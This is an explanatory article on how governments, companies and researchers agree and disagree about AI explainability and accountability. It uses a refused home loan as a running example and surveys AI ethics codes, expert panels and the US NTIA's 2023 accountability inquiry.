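# Agreement and disagreement on AI explainability and accountability

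## Explainability, accountability and the parties to the debate

Explainability and accountability are two principles that governments, companies and academics apply to artificial intelligence (AI), especially to systems that help decide who gets a loan or a job. Explainability means that people should be able to learn why a system produced a result, and accountability means that some person or organisation should answer for that result. Both principles have had wide support for years. The disputes are about what they require anyone to do, and one refused loan can illustrate most of them.

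Suppose a bank turns down a woman who wants to borrow against her home. This is an adverse decision, meaning one that refuses, withdraws or worsens something a person sought. The bank relied on a model that estimates how likely she is to default by combining several hundred small decision trees, each a chain of if-then questions about her finances. The outside firm that built the model is the developer, and the bank, which uses it to make decisions about people, is the deployer.

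At least four people now want an explanation. The FCA's *Explaining why the computer says 'no'* (2019), written by officials of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England, describes three of them. The applicant will probably prefer a short summary of which factors raised her estimated risk and what she would have to change to get approved next time. The bank's risk officer has to answer for the model across all the bank's customers, so he or she needs a much fuller understanding of it, along with proof of testing and controls. The supervisor looks for evidence that responsibility inside the bank works as it should. The fourth person is the engineer who built the model and wants to find its faults.

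Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, tried to produce an explanation for each of these audiences. Their data came from FICO, the company behind the credit score that more than 90 per cent of top US lenders use. Lenders got reasons for each prediction, and regulators got a stress test under extreme conditions. For applicants, the software looked for changes that would turn a refusal into an approval, and it found some for 99 per cent of the people in the test data. Data scientists got two simple rules that accounted for up to 72 per cent of the dataset. The models were proofs of concept, and suggesting a change is easier than suggesting one a borrower can make. Still, the work shows that these audiences need different explanations, since a stress test does not help an applicant asking about her own file.

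### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

Explainability is how well someone can explain a system's output to a person in terms that person can use. Interpretability is how well people can understand a model's inner workings. Transparency is the disclosure of information about a system, such as its existence, purpose, data, testing or limits.

Organisations define these terms differently. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, distinguish the first two much as above: explainability concerns why a model recommended accepting an application, and interpretability concerns how it got there. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reverses this in *AI RMF 1.0*, its voluntary framework for managing AI risks, where explainability concerns "how" and interpretability "why". The meaning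 of transparency varies too. In the European Union's AI Act, it extends to technical documentation and whatever a deployer needs to make sense of a system's output, according to *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025). Two organisations can therefore both endorse "explainable AI" and mean different things by it.

The bank could supply any one of the three without the others. It could be transparent by disclosing that it uses a statistical model and publishing the data sources and error rate, but the applicant still would not know why the bank refused her. It could explain the decision by telling her that it would have approved the loan had her average debt been 15 per cent lower, but the several hundred trees would remain unreadable. Or it could score her with a ten-line table of points that any clerk could follow, but keep the table secret.

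*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) uses the term "black box" both for models too complicated for a human to understand and for proprietary models. Disclosure solves only the problem of secrecy. A bank could publish every decision tree in a complicated model, and an applicant would still not understand its decision.

Some people need an explanation even when a model is interpretable. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues treat interpretable models as explainable by nature, which is true for readers with the relevant training. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, observes that consumers sometimes receive formulas and weights without being told how these apply to their own situation.

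An explanation can also be clear but wrong. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), another NIST publication, therefore separates two tests: whether the recipient understands the explanation, and whether it correctly reflects how the system reached its output. An explanation that passes the second test is faithful. If the bank's letter cited the applicant's income when the model's decision actually depended on the age of her credit history, she would understand the letter, spend a year raising her income, and quite possibly get the same answer.

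### Accountability

Accountability is a relation between parties, so no model can be accountable on its own. *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) defines it as a relation between an agent, which must justify its conduct, and a forum, which supervises, questions and judges the agent. The paper names three necessary conditions. The agent has to recognise the forum's authority. The forum has to be able to interrogate the agent from outside, because an agent accountable only to itself is not accountable. The forum's scrutiny also has to limit how the agent can use its power.

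Novelli and colleagues give the example of a bank that answers to a loan customer for its creditworthiness algorithm, on the ground that discriminatory data went into it. The customer requests an explanation and may get the decision revised. If the forum is the banking supervisor instead of the customer, most other elements of the accountability relationship change too. The supervisor inspects the bank to determine whether its lending is sound, and can impose restrictions.

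Disclosure alone creates no such relation. The bank's web page about its model gives nobody the standing to question the bank, and the bank faces no consequences if the page reveals something bad. Goodman (2024) makes the same point in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, written for a US government agency: "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable." Information contributes to accountability when regulators, courts or customers can act on it. This is compatible with NIST's formula that accountability presupposes transparency. Transparency is necessary, since a forum can hardly question what it cannot see, but it is not sufficient.

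Even if a bank's letter of refusal faithfully explains its decision, the bank remains unaccountable if the applicant has nowhere to take the letter. Conversely, a court might penalise the bank because its approval figures show discrimination, even if nobody has explained any of its refusals. Novelli and colleagues recognise that some regimes punish without requiring an account, but regard them as surrogates for the full accountability relation.

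Górski distinguishes between explaining a decision and justifying it. An explanation shows how the model reached the result, whereas a justification shows that the result is acceptable under legal, procedural and social norms. Accountability requires justification, so a bank can fully explain a decision and still be unable to defend it. For example, if the letter accurately reports that the applicant's age, 55, contributed 40 per cent towards the rejection, the bank has explained its decision but has also given her a strong argument against it.

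An outside developer further complicates accountability. One firm built the model, another may have supplied the data, and the bank set the threshold for approval. Novelli and colleagues describe how such arrangements produce accountability gaps, in which every participant contributed to the decision but none answers for it. They also describe the reverse, in which several forums with different criteria each add procedures to the same decision.

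### Principle, requirement and method

Agreement on explainability or accountability can exist at three levels, one of which is principle. A principle is a stated value, for example that lenders should explain why they refuse a loan. Principles usually appear in soft law, meaning codes, guidelines and commitments that no court enforces.

A requirement is a duty specific enough for someone to breach. For example, the Fair Practices Code of India's central bank requires a lender that rejects a loan application to give the main reason or reasons in writing, so a lender that sends no reasons has broken the rule.

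The Indian rule leaves much of the method, meaning the procedure for fulfilling the duty, open. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, a bank whose model consists of several hundred decision trees has no coefficient to quote. It could name the feature that an approximation of the model ranks highest, state the change that would have reversed the decision, or have a loan officer write a sentence afterwards. Letters based on these three methods might well give the applicant three different main reasons.

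Patrick Hall, commenting on a draft of NIST's four principles, reported that well-meaning organisations feared spending years and millions of dollars on explaining their decisions, only to learn that the regulator rejected their technique or that it was inaccurate. A company with that worry can sincerely support explainability as a principle and still resist a requirement to provide it until there is an agreed method.

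### Readable models and explanations after the fact

How hard it is to find a method of explanation depends on the model. Some models, such as short decision trees, tables of points and simple regressions, are readable by design and serve as their own explanation. Others are not readable and need a post-hoc explanation, which a separate technique produces afterwards.

Two kinds of post-hoc explanation recur in the debate. Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to an output. SHAP, a widely used tool, does this using Shapley values, a concept from game theory. A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have had to differ to change the decision. Górski's 55-year-old might learn from feature attribution that her age counted for 40 per cent, and from a counterfactual that the bank would have approved her at 50 or younger. She cannot act on either explanation,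 though her lawyer could. A more practical counterfactual would include only changes she could make, such as cancelling credit cards.

Some researchers think post-hoc explanation is a mistake when the stakes are high. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build interpretable models instead, and that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice. She has proposed that nobody should use a black box for such decisions without proving that no interpretable model is nearly as accurate. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, that rule would probably keep black boxes out of high-stakes decisions almost entirely.

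The central disagreement is over how much accuracy is lost by making a model readable. The FCA and Bank of England officials expected a simpler model to lose accuracy in many cases; Rudin denies that this is generally true. On the FICO data, Davis and colleagues reached 74.75 per cent accuracy with a neural network and 70 to 72 per cent with simple rules. That gap is real, but they did not regard any of their models as the most accurate possible, so their results do not settle the disagreement. If Rudin is right, a legislature could require readable models and much of the difficulty about method would disappear, but if she is wrong, the same law would make lenders misjudge more applicants.

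Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are harder to explain because they have billions of parameters and their output can vary for the same input. In 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, citing Singapore's financial regulator, reported a general lack of established methods for explaining that output.

### The parties and their interests

Researchers have grouped the participants in several ways. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) puts the operator of a tool, the director of the company and the company's clients in one community of "users". That grouping may suit a software designer, but it hides the director's obligation to answer to the client, which is the relation that matters for accountability.

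Affected people, like the refused applicant, stand to gain most from a duty to explain because it gives them a reason they can check, contest or act on. But the duty can also harm them. Detailed explanations can reveal sensitive personal or financial data, as the CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025) warns, and a lender that switches to a cruder model will turn away some sound borrowers. Civil society groups advocate for affected people and can use disclosures in complaints and lawsuits. They have reason to fear a duty that firms can meet on paper, which Górski calls a regulatory fiction.

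General wording appeals to legislators because people who disagree about details can still vote for it. Novelli and colleagues note that rules framed around values leave more discretion to whoever writes the detailed provisions later. Legislators who choose such wording give up some control over what the duty comes to mean.

Sectoral regulators, which oversee a single industry such as banking or insurance, need explanations to check whether firms comply with the law. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think supervisors are unlikely to trust results that nobody can understand. They also warn that very strict demands could block useful innovation, and that regulators will have to train staff to evaluate complex models.

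Independent auditors, who evaluate systems they neither built nor use, gain a market from any law that requires audits. But they lack a clear standard to audit against, since the CFA Institute finds no universal benchmark for the quality of an explanation. Academics develop explanation methods and produce much of the criticism of them. Legal demand for explanations gives their work influence, though some, such as Rudin, would prefer that the law required something else.

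Goodman classed about 48 per cent of the organisations that commented to the US agency as "industry", including trade associations. The label covers firms whose interests conflict. A developer's model is its commercial asset, and Phillips and colleagues caution that several explanations, pieced together, could expose proprietary details. Vendors are therefore reluctant to tell banks how their models work, but banks generally have to meet their supervisors' rules on models whether they built or bought them. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half of the responding firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. A bank in that position has good reason to want disclosure duties for developers, while the developer would rather the duty stayed with the bank, since the bank made the decision.

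Interests also diverge within a company. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) contrasts managers, who want explanations that build trust, with developers, who want efficiency. The formal record that an auditor expects may suit neither. In practice, engineers' needs often come first. A survey by Bhatt and colleagues, summarised in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, found that firms often used explanations only for internal troubleshooting and did not show them to users. A lender can therefore invest heavily in explainability without showing any explanation to the applicants it refuses.

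## The published AI principles: what they agree on

Most of the recorded support for explainability and accountability is in codes of AI principles, which companies, governments and professional bodies began to publish in large numbers around 2016. Almost all of these codes are soft law. *Mapping AI Ethics* (Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, 2024) puts the total at several hundred since the early 2010s. Two research teams have counted how many of the codes contain each principle, and their figures are the usual evidence for a worldwide consensus.

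### Two counts of the codes

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) tried to find every published set of AI principles for *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*. No database existed, so they started with four web pages that collected links. They then ran six Google searches on phrases such as "ethical AI" and "AI guidelines" and went through up to 200 results for each. They also followed citations in the documents they found, and added new publications until 23 April 2019. They kept the 84 documents that came from an institution, referred explicitly to AI, took an ethical position and were in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

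Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84, more than any other principle, and responsibility in 60. No principle appeared in all of them.

Both categories are broad. Jobin and colleagues counted explainability, interpretability, understandability, communication and disclosure as transparency, so a company's principles would be among the 73 even if they promised only to tell customers when they were talking to a chatbot. Responsibility included accountability and legal liability, but also "acting with integrity", which does not require answering to a forum. At most 73 documents, therefore, endorsed explainability in the narrower sense, and at most 60 endorsed accountability. The grouping fairly reflects how the field uses these terms. The technology trade association ITI, for instance, treats explainability, interpretability and disclosure as three forms of transparency.

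In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a report from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Jessica Fjeld and colleagues examined a smaller sample of 36 documents. They found accountability in 97 per cent of them, and transparency and explainability in 94 per cent. Jobin and colleagues' figures work out at 71 per cent for responsibility and 87 per cent for transparency. Fjeld and colleagues chose well-known documents, and their accountability theme covered anything from impact assessments to a right of appeal, so the difference does not mean that support for accountability surged within a year.

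### Four kinds of divergence

Jobin and colleagues also found that the documents differed on what each principle means, why it matters, which issues, domains or actors it applies to, and how it should be implemented.

Interpretations of transparency vary widely. The Toronto Declaration, a statement by human rights groups, called for organisations to disclose that they were using AI. The Greens in the European Parliament wanted them to disclose source code, and Britain's Royal College of Physicians wanted the evidence for using a system at all. An organisation could meet any one of these demands without meeting the other two.

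The reasons given for transparency also varied. Deutsche Telekom and IBM presented it as a way to earn trust, while a French report by the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani connected it to democracy. These reasons can lead to different decisions about how much to disclose. A company that wants trust can stop disclosing once its customers feel reassured, which may be well before a citizen has enough information to object.

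The principles differed on who should be responsible. Microsoft's guidelines for chatbots named developers, the Association for Computing Machinery named institutions, and ITI named industry. The software company Sage suggested holding AI itself to account much as one would a person, whereas a UNESCO commission insisted that only humans could ultimately be responsible. Sage's proposal makes little sense under Novelli and colleagues' definition of accountability, because software has nothing to lose when a forum imposes consequences on it.

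Organisations that published AI principles preferred ways of implementing them that matched their own interests. Data protection authorities and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, which allow outside scrutiny, while companies were the main advocates of technical solutions, which they would build and run themselves.

### The wording of three codes

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019. This standard, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), contains a principle on transparency and explainability and another on accountability. More than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities did the preparatory work. Ministers revised both principles in 2024, but the G20 (2019),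 the group of large economies, had drawn its own principles from the OECD text in June 2019, and these keep the original wording.

In 2019 the explainability principle asked AI actors, meaning those who develop, deploy or operate AI, to enable people to challenge an adverse outcome based on "plain and easy-to-understand information on the factors ..." behind the decision. The 2024 revision moved this plain-language information to a different clause and extended it to the sources of the data. Actors should now offer it to everyone affected, whether or not the outcome was adverse, but only "where feasible and useful". The clause on challenges now asks only for information that enables people to challenge an adverse outcome.

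The OECD lists this change as a clarification. For the refused borrower in the previous section, it is arguably a step back, since her bank could reply that a plain account of several hundred decision trees is not feasible. The bank already had some leeway under the earlier version, because both versions qualify the whole principle with "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of art".

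The 2019 text had one sentence on accountability, which said that actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles. It did not say to whom they should be accountable. In 2024 the OECD moved two duties from the safety principle to the accountability principle. Actors should manage risks systematically, and they should be able to trace the datasets, processes and decisions behind a system in order to respond to inquiries. Traceability is the most concrete part, because an outsider can check whether the records exist. The text still does not say who may inquire.

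In its 2018 code, Google promised AI systems with "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal". It replaced the code in February 2025. Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) quotes the new commitment to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", a passage that keeps feedback but omits explanations and appeal. Two Google executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, attributed the rewrite to how much the technology had changed since 2018.

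The firmest part of Google's old code was a list of technologies it would not build, including those whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. A critic could have judged an actual product against that clause. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) called the reference to human rights that replaced it "almost meaningless". Google still publishes an annual report on how it applies its principles, most recently *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026), but it can change those principles whenever it likes.

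In June 2019, an expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*. The committee wanted AI systems to continually become more transparent and explainable, and gradually become auditable and traceable. It also called for accountability mechanisms that define the responsibilities of developers, users and recipients, and for telling people about possible risks and effects. The wording is close to the OECD's, but the Chinese principles ask for improvement over time, so a developer whose system is opaque today can say that it is still improving.

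The table separates the words that leave room for almost any conduct from those specific enough for someone to breach.

| Code | Too open to breach | Specific enough to breach |
|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019 wording in the G20 text | "meaningful information, appropriate to the context"; "accountable for the proper functioning" | Making people aware that they are dealing with AI; giving the factors and logic to a person who challenges an outcome |
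| OECD, 2024 revision | "where feasible and useful"; risk management according to each actor's role | Making people aware that they are dealing with AI; keeping traceable records of datasets, processes and decisions |
| Google, 2018 | "relevant explanations"; "appropriate opportunities for feedback" | Offering some form of appeal; not building the listed technologies |
| Google, 2025 | "appropriate human oversight, due diligence" | Having a feedback mechanism at all |
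| Chinese expert committee, 2019 | Continual improvement in explainability; gradual progress towards auditability | Telling people about possible risks and effects |

The right-hand column contains the phrases that a legislature could copy into a statute without first deciding what they mean. Even these are not requirements in the full sense, because no court or regulator enforces them. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment, and governments are expected to do their best to follow it.

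### What the counts measure

A count of principles shows how many organisations mentioned a term, but not what they meant by it or what they would give up to comply. The Atlantic Council (2021) described adopting such statements as "relatively low cost and low commitment", and thought it much harder to specify what transparency or explainability involves. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, a catalogue by a civil society group, labels each document by type. Deutsche Telekom's guidelines, for example, are a voluntary commitment, while the Norwegian data protection authority's paper is a recommendation to others, but Jobin and colleagues' totals combine the two types.

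The diplomacy of 2019 shows how easily governments can agree on AI principles. When G20 ministers met in June, The Japan Times (2019) reported that China and Russia were taking part in the talks but had not signed the OECD principles. The ministers still issued a statement that the G20 "supports" almost identical text, less than three weeks after the OECD adopted its principles. Governments with very different ideas about what citizens may ask of the state could all endorse the text, partly because it did not address those ideas.

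The sample also leans heavily towards rich countries. The United States produced 21 of Jobin and colleagues' 84 documents and the United Kingdom 13. National issuers in Asia accounted for eight, half of them Japanese, and no African or South American country had a document of its own. "The global south is missing in the landscape", Anna Jobin said in Science|Business' *Who should write the rules for AI?* (2019). The method contributed to this. A code that existed only in Chinese, Arabic or Spanish could not qualify, and Jobin and colleagues acknowledge that their search probably favoured English. Their sample contains nothing from mainland China. So the counts show a consensus among institutions in wealthy, mostly Western countries. The G20 statement suggests that other countries accept the same wording, though it is weak evidence that they interpret it the same way.

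Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3* (Giardini and Fischer, 2024) compares the national rules that governments used to implement the OECD's explainability principle after endorsing it. It found a "patchwork". Some rules concern watermarks on AI output, others require companies to disclose information unprompted, and others let users request it. Even jurisdictions with the same type of requirement differed in the details.

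The legal force of the rules varied too. The Chinese rules that Giardini and Fischer examined were regulations on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, while the US ones were a blueprint for a bill of rights, an executive order and a voluntary framework from NIST. The United States had signed the OECD principles in 2019 and China had not, so signing was evidently a poor guide to whether a government would impose binding rules on companies.

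### Did the principles serve to avoid law?

Critics explain the vagueness of the codes as a way for companies to avoid regulation. On their account, a company that expects regulation publishes its own principles. When legislators propose a duty, the company can answer that it already does this voluntarily, and legislators must then show that self-regulation has failed before they can justify a statute. In the meantime, the company decides what its principles mean. Jobin and colleagues report the suspicion that the private sector uses soft law to "eschew regulation altogether", a charge they trace to the scholar Ben Wagner. They also report a related complaint that high-level codes turn social problems into technical ones, which engineers inside the company can then declare solved.

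The philosopher Thomas Metzinger described something similar. He belonged to the High-Level Expert Group that wrote ethics guidelines for the European Commission, and he worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. One was AI that people could no longer understand and control. In a newspaper article, *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), he wrote that members from industry were among those who insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The published guidelines referred to concerns instead. This is one participant's account of a negotiation that disappointed him, but it describes people with a commercial interest removing wording that someone could breach.

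Motive is hard to establish from documents alone. Private companies issued 19 of the 84 documents and government agencies issued 18, so corporate evasion does not easily explain them all. A government that wants to avoid binding rules can just decline to pass them. Many officials probably wrote principles because they did not yet know what to require.

Defenders of soft law reply, with some evidence, that it prepared the way for statutes. The OECD's definition of an AI system, updated in November 2023, reappears almost word for word in the EU AI Act. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, set up a committee to examine whether AI needed a legal framework, and *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020) reviewed the existing soft law for it. A treaty on AI followed in 2024. The OECD also concluded, in its own five-year review, that its principles were a useful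 reference for national policymaking, although an outside reviewer might have been more critical.

The EU and South Korea have both passed AI statutes that include duties to explain, so the strong version of the charge, that principles would keep law away, has not held up. A weaker version, that the codes delayed legislation by several years and softened it, may well be true, but nobody can observe what legislatures would have done without them. The defenders' best evidence is a shared definition, which establishes which systems a law covers but not what the owners of those systems must do. On explainability, the OECD added the words "where feasible and useful" in the same year that the EU adopted its Act, so soft law was not steadily becoming firmer.

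### What individual experts think

The counts cover institutions, whose statements pass through committees and lawyers. *AI Explainability*, a 2025 article that MIT Sloan Management Review produced with the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), reports the views of individuals. In its panel of 30 academics and practitioners, 77 per cent disagreed or strongly disagreed with the statement "Effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems."

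Their main argument was that people cannot check what they do not understand. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank in Singapore warned that without insight into how a system reaches its conclusions, human involvement becomes "a rubber stamp". Richard Benjamins of RAIght.ai said that a doctor, for example, should not accept a system's diagnosis without understanding the reason for it. Others thought people were entitled to an explanation whether or not it improved oversight, because they need one to contest a decision.

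Some panellists were much more sceptical. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management called AI explainability "a fallacy", arguing that the systems now rival the human brain in complexity. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute supported explainability but accepted that it is sometimes impossible, and would then rely on strong oversight and expertise in the field. David Hardoon of Standard Chartered Bank asked what needs explaining, to whom and for what purpose, questions the codes largely leave open.

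The 77 per cent figure should be read with caution, because the magazine and BCG assembled the panel themselves and 30 people cannot stand for a profession. The statement was also easy to reject, since panellists did not have to accept any loss of accuracy or extra expense in doing so. The same project surveyed executives in spring 2025 and received 1,221 responses about how far their organisations address responsible AI, but the article gives no results from that survey on explainability, so it does not show whether companies do what the panel recommends. In the previous year's round, MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Fragmented Landscape Is No Excuse for Global Companies* found that 72 per cent of its panel disagreed that codes and standards were aligned well enough internationally for global companies to apply them effectively. Across the two rounds, most panellists thought that explanations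 matter but that the world had not settled on how to put such commitments into practice.

Some experimental evidence also goes against the assumption that explanations make people better overseers. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a study in which evaluators screened real entries to a social impact competition run through MIT Solve. Some evaluators worked alone, some received AI recommendations without explanations, and some received recommendations with a narrative explanation. Recommendations without explanations improved the quality of decisions. Narrative explanations made evaluators more likely to follow the AI and less likely to challenge it when it was wrong, but did not improve the outcome.

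This result weakens the rubber-stamp argument, because the explanation itself encouraged people to defer. The finding may not apply to reviewing loan refusals, which is very different from screening competition entries, and a list of the factors that actually drove a score might have a different effect from a fluent narrative. Specialists are cautious as well. The description of a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, calls the conditions for effective human oversight "ill-understood" and leaves open whether explanations can help people grasp what a system can and cannot do. Requiring both an explanation and a human reviewer by law may therefore lead the reviewer to agree with the machine more often, including when it is wrong.

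## The US government's 2023 inquiry into AI accountability

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked companies, advocacy groups and the public how to hold the builders and users of AI accountable, and how much of that accountability should be required by law. The published codes had mostly left this question open. The NTIA is the part of the US Department of Commerce that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. It could recommend rules for AI but could not impose them.

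The NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) contained 34 questions and allowed two months for replies. The agency asked about "self-regulatory, regulatory, and other measures" that would give outsiders reliable evidence that an AI system is legal, effective and safe. Its questions included what audits cost and whether the lack of a federal AI law was a barrier to accountability.

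### Who replied

The NTIA received more than 1,440 comments, and one of its employees read them all. Goodman, whose report the agency published in March 2024, attributes about 1,250 of them to individuals and about 175 to organisations. Of the organisations, 48 per cent were from industry, 37 per cent were nonprofit advocacy groups and 15 per cent were academic or other research bodies. Companies and their trade associations therefore sent about 84 comments, or about 6 per cent of the total.

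Individuals mostly raised different issues from organisations. Goodman found that about 47 per cent of them objected to generative AI being trained on copyrighted work without consent, payment or credit. Many also feared malicious uses of AI, or doubted the credibility of the people building it and making policy for it. Imbue's *The need for trust*, an analysis by an AI company, used a language model to classify about 1,200 of these comments and checked the results against human classifications. Job losses and copyright were the most common concerns, while discrimination, which experts often discuss, ranked far lower. Three quarters of the individuals wanted AI regulated.

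These figures do not represent the American public. Artists make up 1.6 per cent of the US workforce but 21 per cent of the individual commenters, according to Imbue. An illustrator knows that a model can imitate her work, but a borrower who was refused a loan may not know that a model scored her. The people with the most to gain from an explanation were therefore among the least likely to comment, and the lack of comments from them is poor evidence that they do not want one.

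The organisations wrote about audits, standards, disclosure and above all privacy, which more than 90 per cent of them mentioned. Goodman's report focuses on the same topics. It barely covers copyright, which it leaves to the Patent and Trademark Office and the Copyright Office, so the most common complaint from the largest group of commenters had almost no influence on the recommendations.

### Where the agency found agreement

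The NTIA listed ten areas of agreement. The NTIA's *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024) describes them as "significant plurality (if not majority) sentiments", and the agency gave few counts, so a reader cannot tell which of them most commenters supported. Five bear directly on who would have to do what:

- duties should increase with risk;
- developers and deployers should share responsibility along the supply chain;
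- each sector should have its own rules, with some central expertise in government;
- evaluations should follow common standards;
- evaluators should have access to the systems they evaluate.

Commenters who agreed about risk defined it in two different ways. Some measured it by use, so that any system affecting people's rights or safety would deserve extra scrutiny. Others measured it by a model's capability, regardless of its use. For example, a bank's credit model is high-risk by the first measure but poses trivial risk by the second.

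Companies in particular liked the phrase. Imbue's *Where are the good policy ideas?* found that 20 corporations, including Imbue, used the exact words "risk-based" in their comments, and that only Imbue opposed the approach. Imbue objected that risk regulation relies on companies' internal assessments at the expense of lawsuits and individual rights. It thought making companies liable for what they build would restrain them much more than requiring audits.

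Commenters tended to place the heavier duty on others in the AI supply chain. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, told the NTIA that any obligation to inform people about a tool should rest with the deployer, because the deployer exposes people to it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a lobby group for businesses of all sizes, argued in *NTIA AI Accountability 6 12 23* (2023) that developers should not be able to shift the whole burden to a deployer that had followed the instructions. Anthropic, a developer, opposed any regime that made developers solely liable in its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023). All three could accept shared responsibility.

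Commenters also disagreed about how much access companies should provide. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that was testing models for dangerous abilities, wanted auditors to have everything a thief would have after stealing the model. Anthropic wanted audits to use the minimum information needed. Mastercard thought companies were best placed to weigh transparency against other interests, such as keeping fraudsters from learning how to evade detection.

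Commenters could support common standards more easily because so few existed. Goodman notes that the main international bodies take about three years to produce a standard, and that the published and draft standards commenters cited would cost more than $1,700 in total. A small advocacy group would find it expensive even to read the rules it might want to change.

### The accountability chain

Goodman models accountability as a chain with three links. The first is information, which developers and deployers provide by documenting their systems, disclosing facts about them and giving outsiders access. The second is evaluation, which includes audits and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail to expose its flaws). The third is consequences, which regulators, courts or customers can impose. She calls the first two links "inputs" to accountability.

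In the bank's case, the developer would record which past loans it used to build the credit model and pass those records on. An auditor would use them to test whether the model turns down equally creditworthy people at different rates depending on their race. A regulator could then fine the bank, or a refused applicant could sue it. If the developer keeps no records, the auditor has little evidence for testing the model, and if nobody can act on the auditor's findings, the bank can ignore them.

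The model is useful because it shows what a proposal leaves out. A law that requires only disclosure supplies one link, and a law that requires an audit without saying what happens after a bad result supplies two. The model also suited an agency trying to reconcile its commenters, since a company that supported documentation and a union that wanted penalties could both find their proposals in the chain.

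Explanations for the people affected have only a small place in the inquiry. Goodman suggests about a dozen questions for auditors, including whether a system is explainable enough for people to question whether its outputs are justified. An auditor would therefore check explainability, but a borrower who was refused a loan would not be given an explanation.

Few of the companies offered more than that. Google DeepMind thought it good practice to disclose a system's general logic, the inputs that usually influence it most, and any inputs left out on purpose, such as race. An applicant would learn from this how the model treats people in general, but not why it refused her. Anthropic thought it was too early for laws requiring interpretable models, because developers could not comply with them and nobody yet knew how to measure interpretability. It also warned governments about "explanations"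 that give no real insight into a model, though it thought explainability requirements for the most capable models might become reasonable later. Anthropic was writing about large language models, so its argument does not apply to credit scoring, where interpretable models exist.

### Who wanted legal duties

The commenters disagreed about whether the law should require any of this. Imbue found that, in general, companies and trade associations favoured self-regulation, while nonprofits and academics wanted enforceable standards. Several large companies broke with this pattern in their letters.

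Outside industry, the AFL-CIO, the main federation of US trade unions, wanted mandatory audits because it considered voluntary ones insufficient. Data & Society, a research institute, called for a mandatory accountability framework. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), in *NTIA Request for Comment*, asked for compulsory impact assessments, audits and certifications, but argued that none would have a meaningful effect without clear legal standards and enforceable remedies. Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, three advocacy groups that also supported compulsory measures, warned in a separate paper that regimes built mainly on auditing tend to strengthen the biggest companies and overburden small ones.

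Anthropic proposed some of the most specific duties of any company. It wanted the law to make outside red-teaming a condition of releasing an advanced model. Developers would also have to disclose their evaluation methods and results, though not necessarily to the public, and confidentially register large training runs with their government before starting them. But Anthropic said good outside red-teaming had to exist before it became compulsory, and at the time almost everyone who could do it worked for the AI companies.

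Microsoft wanted licensing for companies that develop foundation models (the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT) and for those that run the data centres. In *Governing AI*, its president, Brad Smith (2023), envisaged advance notice of large training runs, testing by internal and external experts, and several checkpoints. In July 2023, the company included support for a licensing regime in a list of voluntary commitments (Microsoft, 2023).

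One of Goodman's footnotes lists OpenAI among those who thought voluntary commitments would suffice. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) did offer such commitments, but as something companies could do "even before new laws are fully implemented". It also supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. Goodman records this elsewhere in the report, but the footnote on its own misrepresents OpenAI's position.

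Critics suspected that large companies wanted licences because small ones would struggle to get them. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reported fears of "regulatory capture", in which big companies shape the rules that govern them. Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, told the NTIA that mandatory licensing would probably create a "regulatory moat" around established firms. The suspicion is reasonable, but it does not show that the safety argument was insincere. Some groups with no models to sell, such as the Center for AI Safety, also wanted certification before release.

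The accountancy firm PwC proposed requiring companies to disclose any outside assurance of their AI or state that there had been none. Hiring an auditor would remain optional. PwC sells assurance, so it stood to gain from the rule. BSA, a trade association for software companies, supported compulsory impact assessments for both developers and deployers as long as these stayed internal. It argued that companies would look less hard for problems if they had to publish their assessments.

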